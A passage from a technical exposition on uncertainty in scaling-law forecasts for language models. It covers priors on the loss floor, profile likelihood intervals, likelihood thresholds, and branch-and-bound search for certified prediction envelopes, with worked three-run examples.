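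### When the prior decides the forecast

When a ladder's losses are far above the floor E, they provide little information about E, so the prior on E can determine much of the forecast. The next table shows this for the three-run ladder with two analysts. One analyst's prior on E has a mean of 1.9 and the other's has a mean of 2.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both analysts use the same three losses, which give E = 2.0 without a prior.

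| Noise in each loss | Forecast, prior at 1.9 | Forecast, prior at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.07 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| 0.03 | 2.02 | 2.14 |

The analysts' forecasts nearly agree when the noise is 0.002 but differ by about 0.12 when it is 0.03, and at that higher level neither analyst has much reason to change their mind. There, the forecast's standard deviation under a straight-line approximation is 0.18 without a prior and 0.033 with either analyst's prior. Almost all of the apparent precision therefore comes from the prior, which a reader could not tell from one posterior alone.

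A prior on α has a similar effect because E and α are closely linked. In this ladder, a firm prior that raises α by 0.02 raises the forecast by about 0.03. Borrowing a narrow range of exponents from earlier studies can therefore fix E indirectly. Published exponents may not be accurate enough for that, given the differences between Chinchilla fits.

A flat prior isn't neutral either, because it is flat only in particular coordinates. If log E is uniform, with E between 0.000001 and 2, the prior probability that E is below 0.01 is 63%, compared with only 0.5% if E itself is uniform over that range. With the log-uniform prior, most of the posterior may therefore end up below 0.01 if the ladder can't rule out a floor near zero.

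Fixing E is equivalent to a prior with no spread. McCourt and colleagues took their fixed value, 1.55, from the runs without hardware errors. Changing it to 1.85 raised the exponent for model size to about 0.3 in those runs but did not meaningfully change the other coefficients. Their bootstrap intervals are conditional on the chosen E. The best safeguard is to repeat the forecast with several reasonable priors and report how much it changes.

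### A network trained on synthetic scaling curves

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a much richer prior on the curve itself. They argue that MCMC on the usual formulas has trouble with irregular curves, such as those where the error falls, rises and falls again. They instead use a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on artificial examples to extrapolate curves.

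The training program draws a curve from the prior, adds noise and splits the curve in two. The network takes the first part as input and learns to assign high probability to the points in the second. With enough training and a large enough network, its output approximates the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of new measurements given the observed ones. Predicting from a new ladder then requires no refitting or Markov chain, so it is orders of magnitude faster than MCMC. The prior only has to be easy to sample from, so it doesn't need a usable density formula.

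Some of the synthetic curves fall smoothly, others fall in two to four segments with different shapes, and the rest fall, rise and fall again. The paper compares the network with single best fits of several formulas, including a power law with and without a constant. It also compares it with MCMC versions of such fits and with an earlier network of the same kind designed for training curves. Lee and colleagues report that the network gives better point forecasts and uncertainty estimates than these baselines on many real scaling curves, and that its advantage is clearest when data are scarce.

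The result supports using a broad prior over curve shapes, but the network's intervals still depend on what that prior leaves out. When a synthetic curve falls in several segments, the program always splits it within the last one, so the network never has to predict a change of slope after a fall. The paper argues that such breaks are too hard to foresee and would make the forecasts excessively uncertain. But if the losses in a language-model ladder are still falling, the interval gives little weight to a break between the largest run and the target. The prior also centres on noise of about 0.018 on the scale of its synthetic curves. A noise level of 0.002 is more than two standard deviations below that centre, so the intervals may be too wide for very clean data.

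### Choosing the next run

A posterior can also help decide which run to train next. Lee and colleagues tested their network on this problem, known as Bayesian active learning. When the errors are Gaussian and the straight-line approximation holds, the benefit of a run is known before anyone trains it. Let c be the covariance between the forecast at the target and the predicted loss at a candidate scale, and let v be the variance of that predicted loss. Training one model there reduces the forecast variance by

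c² / (v + σ²)

For the three-run ladder with a flat prior and noise of 0.01, the forecast at s = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.061. One more run changes it as follows:

| Additional run | Extra compute | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat at s = 0 | C₀ | 0.060 |
| Repeat at s = 1 | 10·C₀ | 0.053 |
| Repeat at s = 2 | 100·C₀ | 0.054 |
| New run at s = 3 | 1,000·C₀ | 0.024 |

Repeating the middle run helps slightly more than repeating the largest one and uses a tenth of the compute. The run at s = 3 helps most, but the same compute would be enough for ten more runs at s = 1 and nine more at s = 2, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.022. This comparison assumes that the formula is right and that the repeats have independent errors. If the curve changes shape beyond s = 2, the repeats would give a precise but wrong forecast, while the run at s = 3 could reveal the change.

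## Profile likelihood for parameters and forecasts

In profile likelihood, the analyst takes each candidate value of a parameter or forecast and finds the best fit that has that value. They keep the value if this fit isn't much worse than the best fit overall, and the error model determines how much worse it may be. The method doesn't need a prior, as a Bayesian forecast does, or rely on an ellipsoidal fit region, as a Hessian error bar does.

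### Fixing one parameter and refitting the rest

The deviance D of a parameter set is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit. For independent Gaussian errors with a known standard deviation σ,

D = (S − S_min)/σ²

where S is the sum of squared residuals and S_min is its lowest attainable value. The profile of E takes four steps:

1. Fix E at a chosen value.
2. Refit all the other parameters.
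3. Record the deviance of the result.
4. Repeat for other values of E.

For the three-run ladder with errors of 0.01, S_min is zero and the profile looks like this:

| E fixed at | Best A | Best q | Deviance | Deviance implied by the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.294 | 0.708 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 1.8 | 1.196 | 0.679 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.098 | 0.644 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
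| 2.1 | 0.902 | 0.545 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 0.804 | 0.473 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The refitting in step 2 is essential. Lowering E to 1.9 without refitting A and q would make every predicted loss 0.1 too low and give a deviance of 300, compared with 0.8 after refitting. Zhao and Ren hold the floor E fixed when they plot their forecast band, so the band leaves out every curve in this table except the one at E = 2.0.

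The 95% profile interval for the loss floor E contains every value with a deviance of at most 3.84, and runs from 1.72 to 2.15. The Hessian interval, 1.80 to 2.20, is symmetric about the estimate of 2.00, but it should extend further below the estimate than above it. A slower decay can largely compensate for a lower floor, but a floor of 2.2 is so close to the largest run's loss of 2.36 that the curve would have to bend too sharply to fit the data.

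Simpson and Baker's fit with the room temperature fixed at 10°C was one point on such a profile. Its log-likelihood was 5.78 below the maximum, a deviance of 11.6.

### Fixing the forecast instead

In *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011) applied the same procedure to predictions from models of chemical reactions in cells. For each value z of the prediction, they found the parameters that best fit the data while predicting exactly z, and recorded the deviance. The resulting function of z is the prediction profile likelihood.

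They point out that a prediction can be treated as a parameter if the model is rewritten around it. This is easy for scaling laws because E is simply added to the other terms. In the three-run example, the forecast at s = 5 is z = E + A·q⁵, and substituting for E gives

L = z + A·(q^s − q⁵)

For the Chinchilla formula with a target of N* parameters and D* tokens, it gives

L = z + A·(N^(−α) − N*^(−α)) + B·(D^(−β) − D*^(−β))

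An ordinary fitting program can now hold z fixed and refit the other parameters, as long as it rejects solutions with negative E.

A value z belongs to the interval if at least one parameter set has that forecast and a deviance within the threshold. The interval is therefore the set of forecasts that the fit region produces when the region's tolerance is the likelihood threshold. Its ends are the lowest and highest forecasts in the region, which are also the edges of the prediction envelope at that scale. There may be gaps between the ends if the region has separate pieces. Directed search can find the two ends by optimization, without calculating the whole profile.

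In the three-run example, the 95% interval for the forecast is 1.938 to 2.182:

| Curve | E | A | q | Forecast at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecast | 1.723 | 1.272 | 0.701 | 1.938 |
| Best fit | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 2.078 |
| Highest forecast | 2.152 | 0.851 | 0.511 | 2.182 |

The profile interval extends 0.140 below the best fit and 0.104 above it. The symmetric Hessian interval, 1.958 to 2.197, is nearly as wide but is shifted too high. The deviance is 5.3 at its upper end, well beyond the threshold, and only 2.9 at its lower end, so it excludes some lower forecasts that fit the runs acceptably. The parametric bootstrap interval for the same ladder, about 1.94 to 2.18, agrees closely with the profile interval.

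Unlike a Hessian interval, a profile interval doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, the endpoints of the interval for log loss are the logarithms of the endpoints for loss.

The profile of a forecast can also give a finite interval when the profile of a parameter doesn't. In a cell-receptor model described in *Profile likelihood in systems biology* (Kreutz, Raue and colleagues, 2013), the basic data left three parameters without a finite interval, but only one of the model's time-varying concentrations had an unbounded forecast. Similarly, when every model in a ladder has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, as in the ladders Kricheli and colleagues studied, the profile can be almost flat for A but steep for the forecast at that ratio.

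This interval is for the curve. To get one for the loss of a single new run, Kreutz, Raue and Timmer add the run to the data with an assumed loss z and its own scatter, then refit the model. The new run's interval contains every z that raises the minimum misfit by no more than the threshold. In the example, with a scatter of 0.01 in the new run, this interval is 1.937 to 2.184, almost the same as the curve's.

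### Where 3.84 comes from

The threshold comes from Wilks' theorem. If the formula and error model are right, and an analyst fixes k quantities at their true values and refits the rest, the deviance approaches a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom as the sample grows.

For one forecast, the result follows from the quadratic approximation used in the delta method. If d is a step away from the best fit and Σ is the parameter covariance, then

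D ≈ dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Fixing the forecast at z requires gᵀd = z − ẑ, where g is the forecast's gradient and ẑ is the best-fit forecast. The step that meets this condition with the least deviance is

d = Σg·(z − ẑ)/(gᵀΣg)

and substituting it into D gives

D = (z − ẑ)²/(gᵀΣg)

The denominator is the delta-method variance. At the true forecast, D is therefore the square of a standard normal variable, so D is below 1.96² = 3.84 in 95% of cases.

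The profile and delta-method intervals are identical when the linear approximation is exact, but only the profile interval follows the curve when the fit region is curved. The likelihood threshold can remain accurate even then, because the profile doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer note that it is enough for some change of parameters to make the problem linear across the interval, even if that change is unknown.

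### One forecast or all parameters at once

A region meant to contain the true values of all the parameters at once needs a higher threshold, because k is then the number of parameters. The 95% threshold is 7.81 for three parameters and 11.07 for five. In *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues call single-parameter intervals pointwise and joint ones simultaneous.

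The pointwise threshold of 3.84 suits a developer who wants the loss at a single target scale. Over many repeated ladders, the interval would contain the true value 95% of the time. The joint threshold is for statements that have to be true together, such as a band for the whole curve, or a loss forecast combined with a recommended model size. If the joint region contains the true parameters, every forecast calculated from those parameters falls within the range of forecasts calculated from the region.

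For a single forecast, the joint threshold is larger than necessary. With three parameters, it makes a near-linear interval √(7.81/3.84) = 1.43 times as wide and raises the actual confidence level to about 99.5%. With five, the interval is √(11.07/3.84) = 1.70 times as wide and the level is about 99.9%. In the three-run example, the range grows to 1.864–2.218, which is 1.45 times the pointwise width rather than 1.43 because the region is curved.

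It is the opposite mistake to treat the region within 3.84 as a 95% region for the parameters, because it contains the true values of all three parameters only 72% of the time, and of all five only 43%. The 95% interval for a forecast can still be right, because true parameters outside the region can give a forecast within the range of forecasts from inside it.

Papers sometimes use different thresholds for parameter intervals and prediction intervals, or state them in different units. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (2025) accepts a drop in log-likelihood of up to 1.92 for a single parameter, which is a deviance of 3.84. For its prediction intervals, it samples parameter sets and keeps those within the three-parameter threshold, a log-likelihood drop of about 3.91. Both thresholds are valid, but readers comparing the interval widths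 need to know that they differ.

### From a threshold to a tolerance

Most scaling-law fits don't start from a known σ, so the threshold has to become a tolerance on the fitting loss. For Gaussian errors of unknown size, the most likely variance for any parameter set is S/n, where n is the number of independent runs. Substituting it into the likelihood gives

D = n·ln(S/S_min)

A deviance of at most 3.84 therefore allows S to exceed its minimum by a factor of exp(3.84/n). For Laplace errors of unknown size, the sum of absolute residuals T takes the place of S, and

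D = 2n·ln(T/T_min)

so the allowed factor is exp(3.84/2n).

These formulas are for large samples. With few runs, the estimate of the noise is itself uncertain. For Gaussian errors and a formula that is close to linear in its parameters, Student's t-distribution corrects for this:

(S − S_min)/S_min ≤ t²/(n − p)

where p is the number of parameters and t is the 97.5th percentile for n − p degrees of freedom. The corresponding joint correction uses the F-distribution. The table gives the 95% tolerances for ladders of two sizes.

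| Runs and parameters | Error model | Tolerance for one forecast | Tolerance for a joint region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, 3 parameters | Gaussian, small-sample | 80% | 186% |
| 10 runs, 3 parameters | Gaussian, large-sample | 47% | 118% |
| 10 runs, 3 parameters | Laplace, large-sample | 21% | 48% |
| 123 runs, 5 parameters | Gaussian, small-sample | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| 123 runs, 5 parameters | Gaussian, large-sample | 3.2% | 9.4% |
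| 123 runs, 5 parameters | Laplace, large-sample | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The Gaussian rows are for squared error and the Laplace rows are for absolute error, so part of the difference is just units. The Laplace rows are the better guide for a Chinchilla-style fit whose residuals are mostly far above the Huber threshold.

The 1% tolerance that Mlodozeniec and Frei used matches the 95% threshold at about 390 runs with Gaussian errors and about 190 with Laplace errors. If the formula were right and the errors followed a Laplace distribution, that tolerance would correspond to a confidence level of about 34% on their synthetic ladder of ten runs and about 88% on the 123 Chinchilla runs they also studied.

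The 1% threshold is meant to show how much near-optimal fits can disagree, and the analysis doesn't model the randomness in the losses. At 300 times the largest training compute, forecasts from fits within 1% of the best fit to the ten runs ranged from 0.120 to 0.239. A 95% region for the same runs would contain all of those forecasts and more.

The count n should be the effective sample size. In the earlier example, 100 checkpoints carry about as much information as six independent points, so the large-sample Gaussian tolerance should be about 90%, but using n = 100 gives 4%.

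### How much compute reaches a given loss

A developer may want to know how much compute is needed to reach a certain loss. In the three-run example, the best fit reaches 2.10 when

2 + 0.6^s = 2.10

which gives s = 4.5, or about 320 times the compute of the largest run. But a curve from the earlier calculations, with errors of 0.01 in all three runs, has E = 2.128. Its deviance is 3, so it lies inside the 95% threshold, and it never reaches 2.10 at any scale. The interval for the required compute has no upper end.

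The fastest improvement that the threshold allows reaches a loss of 2.10 at s = 3.4, about 26 times the compute of the largest run. The ladder therefore supports this figure as a lower bound on the compute needed, but it can't rule out that the loss is unreachable.

The profile shows this as a plateau. As the assumed compute increases, the deviance of the best curve that reaches 2.10 at that compute rises toward 1.4, the value in the first table for E = 2.1. The interval therefore has no upper end at any confidence level above about 76%. Raue and colleagues call a parameter practically non-identifiable when its likelihood has a single peak but its confidence interval is infinite in at least one direction.

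For the same question, the delta method gives a finite 95% interval for s, from 2.4 to 6.6. The lower end is implausible too, because at s = 2.4 the best-fit loss is 2.29 and no curve within the threshold comes close to 2.10.

For a less ambitious target loss of 2.20, the best fit gives a compute requirement of 14 times the largest run, with a finite 95% interval of about 6 to 190 times. The interval has a finite upper end only for targets above 2.152, the highest loss floor that the likelihood threshold allows. Near that value, a small change in the target or the noise can raise the upper end by several orders of magnitude.

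Kreutz, Raue and Timmer found the same effect in a simulated chain of two reactions, where substance A turns into B and B into C. They measured only C, 11 times. When the measurements covered 100 time units, the predicted amounts of A and B had finite intervals. When all 11 measurements fell within the first 20 units, while C was still rising, the intervals had no upper bound. The shorter experiment contained too little information about C's final level, which plays the same role as E.

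*Small-Scale Experiments* compared language-model scaling laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs each, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. For a target loss within the range of those estimates, some of the fitted laws would give a finite compute requirement, while others would imply that no amount of compute is enough.

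Scaling curves are nearly flat at large scale, so two curves can differ much more in compute than in loss, even when both reach the target loss. On their synthetic ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the lowest fitting loss, one of which needed 74.6 times as much compute as the other to reach the same loss. An interval for the loss at a fixed compute budget is easier to interpret, and it stays finite as long as E can't be negative.

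### When the threshold is wrong

With few runs, the deviance doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution closely. For ten runs and three parameters, the large-sample Gaussian tolerance of 47% would give an interval that covers the true forecast about 89% of the time instead of 95%. The t-distribution fixes this for near-linear problems. For strongly curved problems or Laplace errors, Kreutz, Raue and Timmer recommend finding the threshold by simulation. Applied to a scaling law, their method has four steps:

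1. Treat the best-fitting curve as the truth, and simulate a new set of losses from it.
2. Fit the law to these losses twice, once freely and once with the forecast fixed at its true value.
3. Record the deviance between the two fits.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the deviances instead of 3.84.

They tested both thresholds on nine predictions from their reaction chain, using 100 simulated data sets. The standard threshold gave slightly more coverage than intended for some predictions, and the simulated threshold gave close to the intended coverage. With 100 data sets, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test would have missed small errors in coverage. The test also used 11 measurements of a system that followed the assumed equations exactly.

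Estimates near a boundary are another exception. *NoLimits.jl* (2026), which describes a statistical software package, recommends profile intervals here because, unlike Hessian intervals, they don't assume normality. Profile intervals also respect the boundary, but the usual threshold may not give them the stated coverage. If the true E is zero and E can't be negative, about half of all ladders will give a best fit of exactly zero. The correct 95% threshold for E is then 2.71, so using 3.84 gives about 97.5% coverage. A forecast that depends on E and several other parameters has no equally simple correction, so simulation is safer.

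A parameter boundary can also determine where the interval ends. If the errors in the three-run ladder are 0.03 instead of 0.01, a curve with E = 0 has a deviance of 2.7, which is below the threshold. The lower end of the forecast interval then depends on the rule that E can't be negative, and would change if E had a different minimum.

Optimizer failures matter too, because every deviance is measured from the best fit. For the four real ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, which have 81 to 149 runs, the Laplace tolerance for one forecast is 1.3% to 2.4%. The fits from a standard grid of starting points were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss, so the optimizer's error ranged from about the size of the tolerance to many times larger. Measuring the tolerance from a minimum that is too high makes the region too large. A profile is a partial check on this. If any of its refits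 has a lower fitting loss than the supposed best fit, the original search failed and should restart from that refit. Refitting can be slow for large models, according to *NoLimits.jl*, but a scaling law has few parameters and is quick to evaluate.

The largest source of error may be the noise level σ. Doubling σ to 0.02 in the three-run example widens the 95% interval from 1.938–2.182 to about 1.75–2.26, which is more than twice as wide, with most of the increase on the low side. If errors are correlated or vary with scale, the analyst should replace S/σ² with eᵀΩ⁻¹e, where e is the vector of residuals and Ω is the error covariance. If Ω is wrong, the nominal 95% interval from the 3.84 cutoff has unknown coverage.

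## Directed search for the highest and lowest forecast

The profile of a forecast takes a separate refit for every candidate value, but a developer usually needs only the two ends of the interval. An optimizer can look for those ends directly. Let F(θ) be the fitting loss of the parameters θ, F_min its lowest possible value, ε the tolerance and L*(θ) the forecast at the target scale. The top of the prediction envelope is the solution to

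maximize L*(θ) subject to F(θ) ≤ F_min + ε

and the bottom is the solution to the same problem with "minimize" in place of "maximize". An ordinary fit makes the fitting loss as small as possible and accepts whatever forecast comes out. Here the forecast is the quantity to optimize, and the fitting loss is only a limit.

If the fit region were an ellipsoid, a formula would give both ends. With H the Hessian, g the gradient of the forecast and L̂ the best-fit forecast, they would be

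L̂ ± √(2ε·gᵀH⁻¹g)

When F is half the deviance and ε is 1.92, this is the 95% delta-method interval, whose upper end is 2.197 in the three-run ladder. That upper end corresponds to moving the parameters to E = 2.196, A = 0.808 and q = 0.506. But the region is curved, and the deviance at that point is about 18, far above the limit of 3.84. A search has to follow the region's actual boundary, which gives an upper end of 2.182.

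Mlodozeniec and Frei search for the highest and lowest forecasts in two ways. Local search is fast and gives a range that the envelope must contain. Branch and bound is slower but gives limits that every forecast from the fit region must fall within.

### Local search from 20 starting points

The local search uses SLSQP (sequential least-squares programming), a standard algorithm for optimization under constraints. At each step, it approximates the limit on the fitting loss with a linear function and the forecast with a quadratic one. It solves this easier problem, moves toward the solution, and makes new approximations there. It stops when no small change in the parameters would raise the forecast (or lower it, when searching for the lowest) without breaking the limit.

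A different part of the fit region may still contain a more extreme forecast, so the search starts from 20 points. One is the fit from Chinchilla Approach 3. Up to nine others are fits from the same grid of searches with a fitting loss no more than 5% higher. The rest are random perturbations of the Approach 3 fit.

Putting a returned fit's parameters into the formula gives its fitting loss and its forecast. If the fitting loss is within the limit and the forecast is 2.18, the envelope reaches at least 2.18, however the search found that fit. The search can fail only by missing a more extreme fit, which makes the range too narrow, never too wide. A wide range from local search is therefore conclusive for the chosen tolerance, but a narrow range could mean either that the data constrain the forecast well or that all 20 searches got stuck at local optima.

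### Results on four real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the local search to four ladders of language models:

| Ladder | Runs | Training compute (FLOPs) | Origin of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ | Read off published figures |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² | Read off published figures |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ | Open scaling suite |
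| DCLM | 149 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | Published training runs |

The DCLM ladder, named after its text collection, has models with 17 million to 17 billion parameters, trained on about 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The analysis left out Delphi's seven largest runs.

On each ladder, they fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula by Approach 3 three times, with 32, 3,125 and 32,768 starting points. They then used SLSQP to search for the highest and lowest forecast loss at 300 times the ladder's largest training compute, for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each search was limited to parameters whose fitting loss was no higher than the corresponding fit had reached.

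With 3,125 starting points, the closest of the three counts to the original 4,500, the extreme fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Each of these fits matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure would have reported.

The differences look smaller in units of loss. On the curve with the original Chinchilla parameters, using 14 times the compute of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.08, and using 146 times the compute lowers it by about 0.12.

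The width of these bands partly reflects how far above the minimum fitting loss Approach 3's optimizer stopped. The limit was the loss that Approach 3 reached, not the true minimum plus a chosen tolerance. If Approach 3 had found the exact minimum, and only one parameter set attained it, no other fit would have met the limit and the band would have had no width. Its fits from 3,125 starting points had losses 2% to 180% above the minimum.

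The percentages are large partly because the lowest possible fitting loss is small. In absolute terms, the Approach 3 fits were within 0.00001 of it. With a Huber threshold of 0.001, that is at most about one percentage point of extra misfit per run. The difference might not be noticeable in a plot of the curve and the data.

More starting points usually lowered the fitting loss and narrowed the band, but on Llama 3 the grid of 32 points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Each grid puts its points at the midpoints of equal intervals, so a finer grid doesn't contain the points of a coarser one and can miss a good starting point that the coarser one included.

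### Bounding the fitting loss over a whole box

Unlike local search, which evaluates one parameter set at a time and can't rule out sets it hasn't tried, branch and bound can rule out whole regions of the parameter space. It divides the space into boxes, each giving a range for every parameter, and calculates an upper limit on how well any parameter set in each box could fit. If that limit is too low, it discards the whole box.

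The calculation needs a cheap and reliable bound for each box, which Mlodozeniec and Frei get from a change of variables. For each input xᵢ, such as parameters or tokens, let xᵢ,min be its smallest value in the ladder, and define

sᵢ = ln(xᵢ / xᵢ,min)

Cᵢ = Aᵢ·xᵢ,min^(−αᵢ)

rᵢ = e^(−αᵢ)

The scaling law becomes

L = E + Σ Cᵢ·rᵢ^(sᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the part of the excess loss that input i contributes at its smallest value, and does not denote compute. The form is the same as E + A·q^s in the three-run ladder, except that sᵢ is measured in natural-log units rather than decades.

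No run lies below the smallest value of any input, so sᵢ is never negative. Raising E, Cᵢ or rᵢ therefore never lowers the predicted loss of any run or the forecast at a larger target scale. (If the target has less of some input than every run in the ladder, its forecast falls as that input's rᵢ rises, so the algorithm uses the opposite end of that range.) Within a box, predictions are lowest when every parameter has its smallest value and highest when every parameter has its largest, so evaluating the formula at those two corners bounds the predictions of every curve in the box.

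The original parameters also allow corner bounds, with α at the opposite end of its range from the others, but these bounds would be very loose. If the smallest run used 10¹⁸ FLOPs, raising α by 0.01 with A fixed cuts that run's predicted excess loss by 34%, so even a narrow box of parameter values would contain very different curves. In the new variables, the same change in α leaves the smallest run's predicted excess loss unchanged and cuts that of a run with 10,000 times the compute by only 9%.

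The corner predictions lead to two bounds on the fitting loss:

1. For each run, calculate the logarithm of the predicted loss at the two corners. Every curve in the box falls between these values.
2. If the logarithm of the measured loss is also between them, the smallest possible error for that run is zero. If it is outside, the smallest possible error is the distance to the nearer value, and every curve in the box misses by at least that much.
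3. Average the Huber penalties of these smallest errors over all the runs. No fit in the box can have a lower fitting loss.
4. Average the Huber penalties of the largest possible errors, which are also at the corners. No fit in the box can have a higher fitting loss.

The lower bound is cautious because it uses the best parameters for each run separately. One run might fit best with a high E and another with a low E, but a single curve can have only one value of E. As the boxes shrink, the parameters can differ less between runs, and the two bounds converge. The argument does not depend specifically on the Huber penalty, and Mlodozeniec and Frei note that most other measures of misfit would work with small changes.

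### One split in the three-run ladder

The three-run ladder is small enough to work through by hand, and squared error on the raw losses keeps the arithmetic simple. With errors of 0.01 and a deviance limit of 3.84, the sum of squared residuals can range from zero to 0.000384.

For example, one box has E from 2.10 to 2.20, A from 0.80 to 0.90 and q from 0.20 to 0.60. The algorithm cuts this box at q = 0.40 because q is its widest side. The table gives the range of predictions between the two corners.

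| | Whole box | Half with q from 0.20 to 0.40 | Half with q from 0.40 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest run (measured 3.00) | 2.90–3.10 | 2.90–3.10 | 2.90–3.10 |
| Middle run (measured 2.60) | 2.26–2.74 | 2.26–2.56 | 2.42–2.74 |
| Largest run (measured 2.36) | 2.132–2.524 | 2.132–2.344 | 2.228–2.524 |
| Lowest possible squared error | 0 | 0.00186 | 0 |
| Highest possible forecast at s = 5 | 2.270 | 2.209 | 2.270 |

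Before the cut, all three measured losses lie inside the predicted ranges, so the box might contain a perfect fit. After the cut, the predicted ranges for the half with the lower q exclude two of the measurements, missing the middle run's loss by 0.040 and the largest run's by 0.016. The squared error anywhere in this half is therefore at least 0.040² + 0.016² = 0.00186, nearly five times the limit, so the algorithm discards this half without trying any other point in it.

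The search keeps the other half, although it may contain no acceptable fit with a forecast near 2.270. The corner with that forecast has E = 2.20, A = 0.90 and q = 0.60, which puts the smallest run at 3.10. The half must be split further to find out whether it contains such a fit. Four splits later, one of the pieces has E from 2.15 to 2.20, A from 0.80 to 0.85 and q from 0.55 to 0.60. Its lowest prediction for the largest run is 2.392, which is 0.032 too high, so the search discards this piece too, along with its possible forecasts of up to 2.266. Further splitting lowers the highest remaining forecast toward 2.182.

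### Ranking the boxes by forecast

The full algorithm for the top of the envelope must first find the minimum fitting loss, because the tolerance is measured from that minimum. It also needs a small slack η so that it can stop after a finite number of splits.

1. Find a nearly optimal fit. Repeatedly split the box with the lowest bound on its fitting loss, and test both corners of each new box as candidate fits. Discard any box that can't beat the best candidate so far. Stop when that candidate is within η/2 of the lowest bound that remains.
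2. Start again with the whole search domain, and this time rank the boxes by their highest possible forecast.
3. Take the box at the top of the ranking. If even its worst-fitting point is certain to be within ε + η of the minimum, stop and report the forecast at its upper corner.
4. Otherwise split it. Discard a half if its lowest possible fitting loss is more than ε above that of the candidate from step 1. Put the other halves back in the ranking and return to step 3.

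When the algorithm stops, no other remaining box can contain a forecast higher than the reported one, and every discarded box lies entirely outside the tolerance. So no fit within ε of the minimum can have a higher forecast. The reported value isn't much too high either, because it comes from a parameter set within ε + η of the minimum. Searching for the lowest forecast in the same way gives the bottom of the envelope.

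The slack need not reduce precision much. In the three-run ladder, a slack of 5% of the allowed squared error would move the reported upper end by at most about 0.002 and the lower end by about 0.004.

Repeating both searches at many target scales produces a band. Different curves may determine its edge at different scales, so the edge of a certified band need not be a scaling curve itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei drew the bands for the four real ladders differently. Each lies between two complete curves, the fits with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest compute, so other fits within the limit may fall outside the band at other scales.

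Step 1 is useful on its own because it gives a lower bound on the fitting loss over the whole search domain. The gap between that bound and any other fit's loss is the most that the loss could still fall. The figures of 2% to 180% for Approach 3 come from this comparison.

### Two good fits with a 74.6-fold difference in compute

Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic ladder to show that the ambiguity can persist even when an optimizer gets close to the minimum. They generated ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, and added 2% noise. Then they fitted the usual constant plus a power law, starting one search near the parameters of each part of the curve.

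The two searches ended at different fits, with fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12%. The certified search showed that the better fit was within 0.02% of the lowest possible fitting loss. Yet the two fits' compute requirements differ by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the largest training compute. The certified envelope for a 1% tolerance runs from 0.120 to 0.239, a factor of two in the loss itself. A better optimizer would not provide a good reason to choose between these fits, because a 0.12% difference in fitting loss is too small to matter with ten noisy runs.

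Leo Breiman named this phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Position* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the existence of many equally good predictive models for one dataset. The near-optimal models form the Rashomon set, and *The Roads Not Taken* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) uses the term predictive multiplicity for the way predictions change across it. For a scaling law, the Rashomon set is the fit region, and the prediction envelope measures the predictive multiplicity at one target scale. Earlier work found exact answers for some kinds of model, including linear classifiers and small decision trees. A scaling law is harder in one respect because its parameters vary continuously and its fitting loss can have several minima.

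The synthetic example shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is, because Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the curve so that several near-optimal laws would fit it. The formula also fits the data rather poorly. The lowest fitting loss, 0.000059, means an average error of about 6% per run, while noise of 2% alone would produce about 1.6%. An analyst who knew the noise level would have reason to doubt the formula before using either forecast. The certificate covers only curves of the fitted form, and the true curve has a different form.

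The band required two searches at each of 49 compute values, one for the upper edge and one for the lower. Each of the 98 searches took at most 45 seconds, and the whole figure took about two minutes on 60 processor cores. Each edge is within 0.05% of a forecast from a fit that meets the limit.

Each branch-and-bound search started from a fit that SLSQP, a local search method, had found near the edge of the range. This saved time without weakening the guarantee, because a poor starting fit would only have slowed the search. Local search widens the range of forecasts known to be reachable, and branch and bound narrows the range that could be possible. The envelope is closely determined when the two ranges are nearly the same.

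### Set inversion and the cost of more parameters

In *Set Inversion via Interval-Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation*, Jaulin and Walter (1993) sought to enclose in boxes every parameter set whose errors stay within known limits. The range of 1.967 to 2.163 for the three-run ladder is the answer to a problem of this kind.

*Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993) describes an algorithm, SIVIA, that sorts boxes of parameter values into three groups. A box is feasible if all its predictions are within the limits and unfeasible if none of its points can meet them. Any other box is indeterminate, and the algorithm keeps halving it until the pieces reach a minimum size. The feasible boxes lie inside the true region, and the feasible and indeterminate boxes together contain it.

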